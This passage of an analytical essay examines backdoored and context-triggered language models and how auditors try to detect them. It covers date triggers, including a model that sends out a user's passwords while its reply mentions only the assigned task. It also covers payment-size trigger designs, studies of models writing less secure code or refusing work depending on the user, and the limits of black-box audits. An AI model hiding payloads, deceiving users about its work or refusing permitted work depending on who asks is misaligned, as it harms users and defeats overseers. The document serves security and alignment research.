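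Further training on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed these backdoors fairly well, and worked better on them than on backdoors with simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the largest model tested. The researchers took the results as initial evidence that standard safety training was enough at the modest scale they tried. The 2024 result is weak evidence about today's much larger models. Testers can also set off this kind of trigger more easily than one tied to a particular election, because they only need to give the model this month's headlines.

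*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) reports a more worrying result about dates. The researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator, the robot from the second film in the series. When told that the year was 1984, in which the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of that film's robot, the opposite of what it had been taught. It had apparently inferred these goals from what it already knew about the films. Someone searching the training examples for a harmful rule about 1984 would therefore find none.

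This method depends on a year that the model already associates with a story. It's unclear whether an attacker could do the same with a future year, for which a model's training data contains only predictions.

These experiments concern what a model writes, but *Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a date trigger in a model that acts. The researchers retrained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, to run commands on a programmer's computer. When the prompt gave a date from 2015 to 2025, the model did routine jobs such as undoing the last saved change to a project. When the date was in 2026, it did the same job but also sent the machine's stored passwords and settings to an outside address, and its reply mentioned only the job.

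On average, across a range of settings for how randomly the model chooses its words, the payload appeared in 99.6 per cent of triggered cases and 0.7 per cent of cases with an earlier date. The rate for earlier dates was highest at one of the least random settings, at 2.2 per cent. The written reply revealed the theft in about 0.16 per cent of triggered cases.

The model lost a few points on most standard benchmarks, but its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell from 0.81 to 0.57. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that such a drop could be a warning sign. They did not compare the model with one retrained on the harmless examples alone, so the retraining itself may have caused some or all of the drop.

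The experiment also shows the weakness of using a date alone as the trigger. Before January 2026, a tester who used the real date would have seen a well-behaved model. Since then, the first job anyone gives the model sets off the payload. A date trigger therefore activates for every user at once, and somebody will probably notice soon. That may suit an attacker who wants to attack only once, such as by sabotage on a single day, but it suits a thief less well.

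A date trigger also requires the model to know the date. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues found in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* that agents do not, by default, account for the time that passes between messages. If nothing in the context gives the date, a model has little basis for inferring it, though recent mail or a calendar will usually reveal it.

### The size of a payment

No published experiment seems to use the size of a payment as the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues tested only the date as a trigger, leaving for future work those that depend on sensitive information, the user's intent or the circumstances of the conversation. The case for a payment-size trigger in a language model therefore rests on argument and on two thefts in which the attackers used ordinary code.

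In 2018 an attacker took over event-stream, a free software module, and added code that reached users of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. The module's distributor, npm, reported in *Details about the event-stream incident* that the code was designed to steal keys only from accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash. The trigger depended on wealth rather than on a moment, but it shows an attacker giving up small gains to concentrate on large ones.

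The theft of about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025 is a closer parallel. Two days earlier, attackers had planted code in the web pages of Safe, the wallet service that Bybit used. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that investigators found the code acted only when a transaction came from one of two addresses, one of which was Bybit's. *How an Attacker Drained $50M from a DeFi Protocol Through Role Escalation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) explains that this condition kept the code hidden from Safe's regular users. The attackers replaced it with clean code two minutes after the transaction. An attacker could not remove a backdoor from downloaded model weights in this way, because the copy stays on the victim's computer.

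In both thefts, a line of code compared a number or an address, which it could do without error. A language model has to judge the stakes and may get them wrong. For example, 900,000 yen is worth only a few thousand euros, 900000 means €9,000 in some payment software that counts in cents, and a character in a novel may wire a fortune to Geneva. If the backdoor triggers in cases like these, the model acts when there is little to gain and may reveal the backdoor.

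This objection is stronger than it first looks because high-value moments are rare. Suppose again that one task in 10,000 is a large payment, and that the backdoor misfires on 0.7 per cent of the others, as the date-triggered model did. It would misfire about 70 times for every large payment. If each misfire had a 1 per cent chance of being noticed, there would be about an even chance that someone noticed at least one of those 70. A misfire rate that looks low in an experiment can therefore be far too high for a backdoor meant for a rare moment.

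But a payload that changes payments can misfire only when there is a payment to change. If one task in 100 involves a payment, the same 0.7 per cent gives less than one misfire for each large payment. The novelist's story has no real account in it, so a misfire would produce at most an odd sentence that she would take for an ordinary error. Reading an amount from a payment form is also no harder than reading a year from a prompt, which the model in *Sleeper Cell* did almost perfectly. The model would still make mistakes with yen and cents, but these would affect a small share of users.

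High-value moments are harder for a backdoored model to recognise when no single number identifies them. The test models that Lamerton and Roger built had to judge whether a user held extreme views. The hidden behaviour appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations that met this condition, and in 1.5 to 2.5 per cent of similar-looking ones that did not. A model trained without examples of when to hold back showed the behaviour in 22 per cent of the similar-looking ones. Recognising a delicate negotiation or the start of a crisis would be at least as hard. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, it is an open question whether current methods can produce a model that judges for itself when to act.

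## Evidence that models already respond differently to different users

Almost all the user-dependent behaviour described so far came from test models that researchers had altered on purpose. Released models can also answer differently depending on who seems to be asking, even with no sign that anyone trained them to. In published experiments, one model wrote more vulnerable code for a client in Tibet, and another more often failed to answer a man who said he was Black. These differences can harm users even without an attacker, and they make backdoors harder to search for.

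### CrowdStrike's study of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known evidence is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion weights. It ran the published weights directly to avoid any filters DeepSeek might have added to its app or online service.

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a request, told the model it was a helpful assistant that generates code. CrowdStrike then added a client, a place or a cause that had no bearing on the tasks, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Including the prompt with no addition, there were 121 configurations. CrowdStrike sent every task in every configuration five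 times, because a model's answers vary from run to run, which made 30,250 requests per model.

A second language model graded the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check this judge, a person graded 85 randomly chosen answers by the same criteria. The judge identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy.

In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases when given a plain prompt, and in 27.2 per cent when the prompt said the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet. This is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes as an increase of almost 50 per cent relative to the baseline.

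One task was to write PHP code to process PayPal payments. DeepSeek-R1 did this securely when the prompt had no extra context. When the prompt mentioned a financial institution in Tibet, the model wrote secret values directly into the code, handled users' data insecurely and produced a program that wasn't valid PHP. It also assured the user that the code followed PayPal's best practices.

CrowdStrike also asked for a complete website in a prompt with several references to Uyghurs. The site worked, but anyone could open its administration panel and see the users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request, and every site had severe flaws. Sites for a football fan club had much milder flaws. CrowdStrike doesn't give the number of repetitions, so these results are more useful as examples than as measurements.

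DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45 per cent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. It often planned the task in detail in its visible reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal. Since no outside filter was present, CrowdStrike concluded that the behaviour came from the model's weights.

CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. This association may then have spread to unrelated work. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, where training on one narrow kind of behaviour makes a model behave badly elsewhere. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation and says it lacks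 the information to settle the cause.

### How much the 27.2 per cent figure can support

Each configuration received 250 answers (50 × 5), so 27.2 per cent is 68 vulnerable answers, against about 48 at baseline. The usual way to compare two such shares is to divide the difference by its standard error, which is the amount by which chance typically moves it. With 0.231 as the average of the two shares, this gives

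*z* = (0.272 − 0.19) / √(2 × 0.231 × 0.769 / 250) ≈ 2.2.

If Tibet made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time. That would be reasonable evidence from a single planned comparison, but CrowdStrike could compare 120 configurations with the plain sentence. Even if none had any effect, about two would be expected to look at least this much worse. To allow for 120 comparisons, *z* would need to be about 3.5. A figure chosen because it is striking is also likely to overstate the true effect.

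The plain sentence may not be the right baseline either. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* repeats figures from CrowdStrike's tests that *The Washington Post* had published earlier. When the request was for an industrial control system with no place named, 22.8 per cent of the code had flaws, so much of the rise from 19 per cent may come from the industrial setting. Against that baseline, adding Tibet raises the rate by 4.4 points, or 11 answers in 250, and *z* falls to about 1.1.

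The same article gives 42.1 per cent for a control system for the Islamic State. DeepSeek-R1 refused 61 per cent of requests on behalf of that group, so the figure probably covers only about 98 answers. Even so, comparing it with the 22.8 per cent gives a *z* of about 3.6, just enough to survive the correction. The strongest single result therefore concerns a terrorist organisation, and few people would want an assistant to write good code for one.

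Pooling the configurations gives a better test of whether a place or cause matters on average. CrowdStrike lists 13 named organisations, as well as 12 general settings and 9 places or causes, counting "none" as an option in each of the last two lists. If the company used the named organisations alone and crossed the other two lists, it would get 13 + 12 × 9 = 121 configurations, which is the number it reports. Tibet would then appear in 12 configurations, with 3,000 answers in total. With 3,000 answers on each side of a comparison, the standard error falls to about one percentage point. With only eight places or causes to compare, a *z* of about 2.7 would be enough, and a true rise of three points would usually produce one.

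That assumes 3,000 independent answers, but they all come from the same 50 tasks. If DeepSeek-R1 nearly always fails some of these tasks and nearly always passes others, the pooled sample is weaker evidence than its size suggests of how the model would do on new ones. CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet led to significantly less secure code. It probably based this on a pooled comparison, but it published neither the pooled rates nor the calculations. Its general claim that such words make code less secure on average is still more credible than the 27.2 per cent figure, because it is based on more answers.

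The judge adds uncertainty too, because it misjudged about 8 of the 85 answers that the person checked, an error rate about as large as the effect. Random errors would make a real difference look smaller. But generated code often contains comments or page titles that mention the client, and a judge that saw the word "Uyghur" might grade the code differently. CrowdStrike doesn't report whether it removed such clues.

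Some accounts of CrowdStrike's tests were less cautious than CrowdStrike's own. FDD (2025), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, says the model's performance declined "dramatically" when it was exposed to politically sensitive slogans, but the tests used ordinary descriptions of clients and places.

### A failed replication

A researcher who posts as gersonkroiz tried to reproduce the result with a colleague and described the work in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. They compared two of CrowdStrike's prominent triggers with a control in four ways:

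- They ran 20 tasks five times each, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.
- They replaced the scale with a yes-or-no question for each task, such as whether the code was open to a particular attack.
- They checked whether the triggers made the model worse at programming in general.
- They ran 282 tasks from CyberSecEval 4, a published set of tests that a program grades by fixed rules.

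They found no noticeable difference in any of the four. In the programming tests, DeepSeek-R1 solved the problems normally even for a company that promoted Falun Gong's ideology, and started to refuse only when the prompt linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group". This is hard to reconcile with CrowdStrike's 45 per cent refusal rate, though the tasks were different.

The failure to replicate CrowdStrike's result is only weak evidence against it. A study with 100 answers in each condition would miss a true rise from 19 to 27.2 per cent about seven times in ten, and one with 282 would miss it about one time in three. The researchers' first grader also rated about 85 per cent of the code as vulnerable without any trigger, against 19 per cent in CrowdStrike's tests. That high baseline left little room for a trigger to raise the rate. One commenter who read the answers agreed that the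 code was that insecure, which suggests that the two teams used very different tasks or standards. The researchers warn that they have no security background and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design.

A model's answers can also depend on which service a team uses to access it. In *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked several models 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed consistently from those of the mostly Western models used for comparison, but answers from the copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. Two teams that both tested DeepSeek-R1 may therefore have tested systems that behave differently.

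Other work on code suggests that a difference of this size arises easily. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) covers 16,117 programs that GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote for users with different demographic descriptions. A scanner flagged 916 security issues, almost all of low severity. There were 48 for the neutral user and between 34 and 71 for each of the descriptions. The researchers found no systematic pattern.

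The rise from 48 to 71 is 48 per cent, slightly more than the 43 per cent behind CrowdStrike's headline. If each description received about the same number of requests, the *z* for this gap is also about 2.1. The researchers reasonably attributed the gap to chance variation among many descriptions. A reader who saw only the highest count might have taken it for discrimination.

Wording changes unrelated to identity can also affect the security of generated code. *The Language of Security* (2026) tests prompts for code with one grammatical component removed at a time, and concludes that phrasing itself can be used to control how secure the code is. Adding "based in Tibet" to a sentence changes its wording as well as the apparent client. CrowdStrike's prompts naming other places and clients partly control for this, since they lengthen the sentence in the same way.

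### Booz Allen's study of five models

In May 2026 the defence contractor Booz Allen ran a broader test, published as *What's in America's Code?* (2026). It compared four Chinese models with Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic. The models wrote new programs, audited a program with ten planted flaws and added features to existing software. The technical appendix lists eight tasks, 27 short descriptions of the client, two prompt languages and five longer personas, with key tests repeated up to 15 times. The published findings cover the English prompts.

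The main comparison was between a neutral request and one for a US federal agency. The firm also measured how often each model refused mock government tasks on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive, such as a tip line for Chinese whistleblowers.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US-government user | Mean refusal rate on sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% | 54% |
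| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% | 2% |

Booz Allen concludes that three of the four Chinese models write more vulnerable code for the US government. It says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws deliberately, and calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment.

The OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, includes Kimi K2.5 among the models that produce significantly more vulnerable code for such users, although Booz Allen found no change for Kimi. Kimi also had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models, below the American model's, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

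The reliability of the percentages is hard to judge, because the charts have no error bars and Booz Allen doesn't report how many answers each figure is based on. The firm scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities. If those were spread evenly over the five models and 27 descriptions, each combination of model and description would have seven or eight answers, divided among the tasks. The actual distribution was certainly uneven, since the firm repeated some tests more often than others.

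An invented example shows why the missing numbers matter. Suppose Qwen3-Coder averages one flaw per program for a neutral user and 2.3 for a federal agency, a rise of 130 per cent. With 15 programs each, that is 15 flaws against about 35, a gap that would rarely arise by chance if the flaws were independent. With seven programs each, it is 7 against 16, which would occasionally arise by chance. A rise of 20 per cent would mean 15 flaws against 18 even with 15 programs each, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Booz Allen's evidence for "three of four" may therefore apply only to Qwen3-Coder.

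The firm attributes the small number of scored runs to refusals, but 70 per cent of the runs went unscored, and the five models refused only about 35 per cent of the sensitive tasks on average. Some runs probably produced nothing to score, because an audit yields a list of findings and no new program. Refusals also affect the comparison between clients. If a model refuses its hardest tasks for one client and attempts them for another, the two sets of programs differ in difficulty, and their vulnerability scores will differ even if the model writes equally secure code for both on the same tasks.

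Booz Allen's account of the refusals contradicts itself. The company wrote matching prompts about China and Russia, and its appendix states that every Chinese vendor complied with the prompts about Russia and refused those about China "in all cases". The chart should therefore show each Chinese model refusing 100 per cent of the time if it covers only the tasks about China, or about half the time if it covers both sets. Qwen3-Coder is at about half, but DeepSeek V4-Pro is at 8 per cent and MiniMax is at 80. The safest reading is that the Chinese models refused these tasks more often than Claude did, by widely varying margins.

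The longer personas also differ in more than the user's employer. The neutral one is a senior software engineer with no further description, while the American one works for a defence contractor, must meet named security standards and takes pride in "hardened" code. Any difference in the model's output could therefore come from the employer or from the emphasis on security. This problem probably doesn't affect the main chart, because its caption refers to a one-line description of a federal agency that doesn't mention security. Booz Allen also tested a Chinese government agency as the client, but its charts show only the American results, so readers can't tell whether Qwen3-Coder writes worse code for the United States or for governments in general.

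Booz Allen describes the flaws as highly obfuscated and says standard scanners missed them. But a source at the firm told Fox News that the analysts had looked for common problems such as hard-coded passwords, outdated encryption and disabled security checks, which ordinary scanners usually check for.

The firm sells AI evaluation, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It ran the study on its own testing platform and recommends more testing of foreign models, along with a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. The measurements could still be right, but the firm's interest is a reason to want the missing numbers. A few related studies exist, but no one appears to have published an independent replication of this one.

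Lukasz Olejnik, a senior research fellow at King's College London, told Fox News that Booz Allen's stronger claims "are not fully supported as presented". He thinks the prompts were unnatural, since a real government employee would be unlikely to tell a model that she works for the FBI. He also thinks the political keywords may have changed the output, and said the firm had not published enough evidence to verify its causal claims or to extend them to Chinese models in general. Booz Allen replied that introducing specific context is best practice in defensive and offensive evaluations.

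The reply answers the complaint about unnatural prompts fairly well but doesn't address the missing evidence. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher who found the study credible, told Fox News that a user needn't state her employer. A coding assistant may read existing files whose licence header names the agency that owns them, which could have the same effect. Olejnik's objection therefore mainly concerns how often the condition arises in a chat window.

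The firm's report mentions accessing models through both online services and local copies, but a representative told Fox News that the team had used the Chinese models online. Heim said that Chinese models accessed online may be more prone to bias. Someone who runs the weights on her own computer would need to know which results came from local copies.

### Stating an identity and sounding like one

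A model can respond quite differently to an identity the user states than to one it infers from the user's wording. Haq and Saldías (2026) separated the two effects in *Dialect vs Demographics*. They asked two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B, to briefly complete 2,219 openings of Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics.

In some prompts the user said he was a white, Black or Singaporean man and a sales executive. In others he didn't describe himself, and the researchers wrote the instruction in standard English, African American Vernacular English or Singlish, the informal English of Singapore. The sentence to be completed was the same throughout, so this is a large paired test.

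Compared with the man who said he was white, Gemma failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for the man who said he was Black and 1.8 points less often for the Singaporean. Refusals fell to nearly zero with the dialects. Qwen never refused, so the refusal result comes from Gemma alone.

Haq and Saldías conclude that safety training reacts to explicit identity words and largely overlooks dialect. Their breakdown is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that Gemma evades more when users describe themselves at all. Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals on policy grounds. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt. Gemma evaded 630 times when the user said they were Black, 848 times in total when the user said they were white or Singaporean (about 424 each), and 95 times for the control prompt, which had no self-description.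 An introduction of any kind therefore made Gemma more than four times as likely to evade.

Gemma may have evaded many prompts because it treated a half-finished Wikipedia sentence after a personal introduction as an incomplete message. This doesn't explain the difference between the white and Black users, whose prompts differed by one word. Gemma's tone also changed. It ended a sentence about anarchism in Algeria by wishing the Black user good luck with his sales work.

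Dialect made the answers less guarded. They were more negative about the people and groups they described than the answers to users who stated an identity, especially on political and religious subjects. Haq and Saldías see a trade-off in which one user gets more refusals and milder wording while another gets blunter answers. They wrote the dialect prompts with a language model's help and checked them against linguistic guides, but did not recruit native speakers. Their results therefore show how the models react to conspicuous markers of a dialect, and real speakers might get different treatment.

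The study builds on work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama 3 model were less accurate for users described as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States. Those models are now old, but the researchers put short biographies before the questions, much as an assistant puts a user's standing instructions before her requests.

If a notary tells an assistant her profession, this may affect its responses differently than writing like a notary would, possibly even in the opposite direction. Haq and Saldías also warn that an assistant with memory could store a remark about a user's identity, which could then affect every later conversation.

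Stored memories can change an assistant's answers in ways that the user doesn't see. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) tested assistants by storing preferences for insecure programming methods in their memories and then asking for code. In one case, Google's Gemini wrote the same vulnerable program with and without the stored preference, but included a security warning only without it. In another, ChatGPT mentioned the preference and used a safer method anyway. The assistants referred to the memory in only 2.3 to 10.3 per cent of answers, so a user who may have forgotten the preference would seldom be reminded of it. These memories contained instructions rather than facts about the user, so following them is partly what the user asked for.

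### Models that barely react

Some models treat users almost identically however they describe themselves. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested models on requests for help with software vulnerabilities, where the user's purpose could reasonably matter. For each piece of software, the model had to explain a flaw, demonstrate it or turn it into a working attack. Security experts graded how much a demonstration would help an attacker, and the researchers used those grades to divide the requests into safe and risky ones.

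One study added a sentence to 50 of its 430 tasks saying the user was a student with a lab assignment, a member of a security team, a tester hired to break into a client's systems, or someone benchmarking models. This had little effect on three of the five models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Of the other two models, Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky request whatever the user said, but the share of safe requests it helped with fell from 53.4 per cent without a description to 37.0 per cent for the student. GPT-5.6 Terra became less cautious, and its refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5 per cent without a description to 20.8 per cent for the student.

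The percentages are consistent with 73 safe requests and 77 risky ones. The counts would then have changed from 39 to 27 for Opus 5.5 (*z* ≈ 2.0) and from 42 to 16 for GPT-5.6 Terra (*z* ≈ 4.3). Given the number of comparisons across four descriptions and five models, the change in Terra is probably real, but the change in Opus 5.5 is only suggestive.

The difference in how models respond to students may come from a provider's filter that reacts to certain words, rather than from the model's weights. In the main experiment, the provider's filters or an automatic switch to another model caused 99.5 per cent of the recorded refusals by closed models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open-weight model of the five, barely changed. Someone who downloads an open-weight model normally doesn't get the provider's filters, so a bias found in the online service may or may not be present in the downloaded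 copy.

### Why these differences don't look like planted triggers

The main reason to think that these differences were not planted is that they are small. The date-triggered model in *Sleeper Cell* was about 140 times as likely to produce its payload with the trigger as without it. In CrowdStrike's most quoted comparison, DeepSeek-R1 was 1.4 times as likely to write vulnerable code when the prompt mentioned a Tibetan client as when it did not. Suppose a reviewer thinks a program is equally likely to have come from either prompt. Finding a flaw in it should raise her estimate for the Tibetan prompt from 50 per cent to only 59. CrowdStrike also stresses that the triggers lower the average security of the code without making every answer insecure.

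The differences are also graded, whereas a backdoor is usually either on or off. DeepSeek-R1's flaw rate was 19 per cent for the plain prompt, 22.8 per cent for an industrial control system, 27.2 per cent with Tibet added and 42.1 per cent for the Islamic State. Presumably no one would have chosen industrial control systems as a political trigger.

The conditions also do not fit a plan against a particular group. A programme directed at the US government should have affected DeepSeek too, but Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek wrote its most secure code in CrowdStrike's tests for American clients. Its successor, V4-Pro, showed a rise of 5 per cent for a federal agency in Booz Allen's study, which is probably indistinguishable from zero. Heim considers it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers planted sleeper agents with these triggers. He sees the differences as a side effect of political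 training and doubts that they are large in practice. *The Washington Post* suggested another ordinary explanation, that training text contains much more good material from programmers in the United States than from programmers in Tibet.

The flaws were ordinary ones, such as exposed passwords and missing login checks. Any competent intruder could exploit them, so they would be a poor way to benefit one particular party. An attacker could still prefer them because they would not arouse suspicion, and a backdoor that rarely fires can be harder to detect. The weak, erratic effect therefore does not rule out a deliberately planted backdoor, but models react to small changes in a prompt anyway, so a backdoor is not needed to explain it.

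Refusals come closer to an on-off rule. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 per cent of coding requests for Falun Gong, while Western models refused almost none. The difference isn't due to chance, and it probably results from training that the developer chose. But a refusal isn't hidden as a backdoor's payload would be, so the user can take her work elsewhere. The code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote in the other 55 per cent of cases is more worrying, because a Falun Gong organisation would have had no obvious reason to distrust it.

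These four main studies show that models respond to ordinary facts, such as an employer, a place or a stated race, and that the response depends heavily on the model and on how somebody accesses it. None of the studies varied a user's personal wealth or the size of a payment, so they don't show how released models behave in the notary's most valuable week. Existing differences in how models treat users could also help an attacker hide a backdoor. If a model already writes slightly worse code for some clients unintentionally, a backdoor that made the code slightly worse still for one of them would be very hard to distinguish from the model's ordinary bias.

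## Why outside testers cannot recreate the condition

CrowdStrike could measure how DeepSeek-R1 treats a Tibetan client because somebody there thought of Tibet and could describe the client in one sentence. A tester looking for a backdoor aimed at a notary would first have to think of notaries, then supply whatever else the condition requires, perhaps a large payment due on Friday and a mailbox full of letters about it.

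The argument that outside testers will usually fail has six steps:

1. A black-box test reveals a triggered behaviour only if one of its prompts meets the condition.
2. The testers don't know the condition.
3. There are too many possible conditions to try them all.
4. A persona that a tester invents lacks the mail, the history and the live accounts of a real user.
5. Real users have all of these but will not publish them.
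6. When people run a model on their own computers, nobody holds a record of all their conversations in which a pattern could show up.

Every step of the argument is open to good objections. They defeat the argument when the trigger is as broad as a country or a language, but it is much stronger when the trigger combines several private facts.

### Finding a backdoor without its trigger

A backdoored model answers much like a clean one when the trigger condition is absent, so a tester learns very little from prompts that don't meet the condition, however many she sends. Haselhorst and colleagues describe an auditor in this position, who must certify a finished model without knowing the trigger or the behaviour it causes.

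This applies only to black-box tests. With an open-weight model, a tester can also scan the weights, and Microsoft has built a scanner to do this. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that their test models had memorised many of the examples used to plant the backdoor. They prompted each model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, using 510 different text-generation settings. The models often wrote out complete poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner picks out recurring strings from this output and checks which of them disturb the model's internal activity in the way a trigger does. It requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload.

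Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed text, has more trouble with varied payloads such as insecure code, and may miss some kinds of backdoor altogether. A private-context trigger would probably be harder to detect too, because the scanner looks for recurring strings, and the examples that taught a model to recognise notaries might be about the same subject but have no phrase in common. A person reading the leaked text might still notice how much of it concerned notaries, so the leak could help even if the string search failed.

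Haselhorst and colleagues compare a suspect model with a reference model without relying on strings. They first retrain the reference until the two match on ordinary prompts, so the sharpest remaining differences are on prompts that meet the condition. The method therefore helps most when somebody already has such prompts to run.

The most encouraging result comes from *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), whose method retrains a limited number of a model's weights. The paper tests it on AuditBench, a collection of models with known hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russian interests in policy analysis. It includes only models that showed their hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than an unaltered model did. Only 7 of the 13 models met this standard, and the method worked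 on all 7.

A method that worked on 65 per cent of such models would still get seven out of seven about one time in twenty. The check also removed the six models whose behaviour was weak or erratic, and these may be the hardest to catch. The two AuditBench behaviours about animal welfare and Russia depend on the subject of a request, which anyone can raise, rather than on who is asking.

Forethought warns that narrow, trigger-based loyalties may leave a fainter trace inside a model than broad ones. In principle, an attacker can also store a condition so that having the model file does not reveal it. Scanning therefore weakens the first step of the argument without removing it, and most community testers send prompts and read the answers instead of scanning.

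### What auditors found at five levels of knowledge

Lamerton and Roger measured how much an auditor needs to know to find a private-context trigger with black-box methods. Their test models, built on Qwen-2.5 at three sizes, respond to a user's extreme views by encouraging extreme action in favour of one politician, the principal. This hidden behaviour appeared at a rate of about 70 per cent at every size.

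The researchers then audited these models and four other versions, limiting the auditor to different levels of knowledge. At the lowest level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At the highest, the auditor knew both the condition and the principal, and only had to confirm the loyalty.

The researchers used five simple methods that they call static. One asks the model directly whom it serves. Two begin the model's answer with the first words of a confession and let it continue. Another removes the assistant's role and has the model complete a sentence about its loyalty, and the last lets the model write the user's side of the conversation too. Each method had ten handwritten prompts, and the researchers collected three answers to each. They also used Petri, an automated tool that plays the user in longer conversations, and ran it 20 times for each model at each level.

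| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate of any static method | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Barely distinguishable from clean models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Barely distinguishable from clean models |
| The condition, but not the principal | 0% | Barely distinguishable from clean models |
| The principal, but not the condition | 17% | Barely distinguishable from clean models |
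| Both | Not counted as an audit | Behaviour appeared in 40 to 70% of conversations |

The 17 per cent figure is 5 answers out of 30, from asking the medium-sized model directly. Even with the principal known, 9 of the 20 combinations of method and model produced nothing. Those combinations covered the three main models and a version trained without examples of when to hold back. Three other versions were even harder to expose, with no method above 3.3 per cent.

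Each zero in the table comes from a small sample. A method that drew out the loyalty in 10 per cent of attempts would still score 0 out of 30 about 4 per cent of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.042), so a single zero can't rule out a true rate near 10 per cent. Three answers to the same prompt are also less informative than answers to three different prompts. Together the zeros are much stronger evidence, because none of the 3,150 answers across seven models, five methods and three levels revealed the loyalty.

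Those 3,150 answers mostly measure whether a model will disclose its loyalty when questioned. All five static methods ask about the loyalty or prompt the model to talk about it. None of them has an angry user gradually reveal what he wants to do, which is the situation that triggers the payload. An answer counted as a disclosure only if it named the politician, the condition and the behaviour. This strict standard was reasonable because models questioned this way often report hidden objectives they don't have. A language model graded the answers first, and when the researchers checked the 106 it had flagged, only 71 were real disclosures.

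The zeros for auditors who knew the condition are less damaging than they look, because those auditors weren't told which politician it involved. Their instructions described only a user with extreme tendencies who wants to act on behalf of "the target entity". The model responded to the wrong politician in at most 1 of 100 prepared conversations, so these auditors could meet the whole condition only by luck. Someone who tried the fifty best-known politicians in turn might have got further.

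At the top level, Petri's conversations set off the behaviour in 40, 50 and 40 per cent of cases for the three main models, and in 70 per cent for the version trained without examples of when to hold back. But the smallest clean model, which had no loyalty, also gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for its backdoored counterpart. Petri had role-played desperate people demanding drastic help, and a small model may go along with such demands whoever they benefit. With only 20 conversations per model, the difference between 40 and 70 per cent is uncertain. An auditor who saw only the backdoored model's score could not have known that it was weak evidence of a backdoor.

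Lamerton and Roger got a clearer result when they repeated the top-level audit of the medium-sized model with four other politicians in place of the real principal. The real principal stood out on three of Petri's four scoring scales. The static methods showed the same pattern, with 18 per cent for the real principal and 4 to 8 per cent for the others. Black-box testing can therefore confirm a specific suspicion fairly well, provided that testers already have the suspicion and a control to compare it with.

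Another experiment suggests that recognising the trigger is easy for an auditor who has answers produced while it was active. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) describes a test model that inserts vulnerabilities when it infers that it is working alongside other AI agents. In ten runs, an auditor with no knowledge of the trigger read 36 unlabelled answers drawn evenly from different conditions. The auditor reported a hidden rule in all ten runs, but also in nine of ten runs on a clean model, so the report alone was almost no evidence of a backdoor. The rule the auditor named was far more informative, because the auditor identified the presence of other agents as the trigger in nine runs on the backdoored model and in none on the clean one.

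Those 36 answers included some the model had given with the trigger present, because the researchers knew to collect them. An outside tester has to get triggered answers herself.

### Near matches

A tester may not have to meet the condition exactly. Microsoft reports that backdoors are "surprisingly tolerant" of altered triggers, and that in some models a single fragment of the trigger is enough to activate them.

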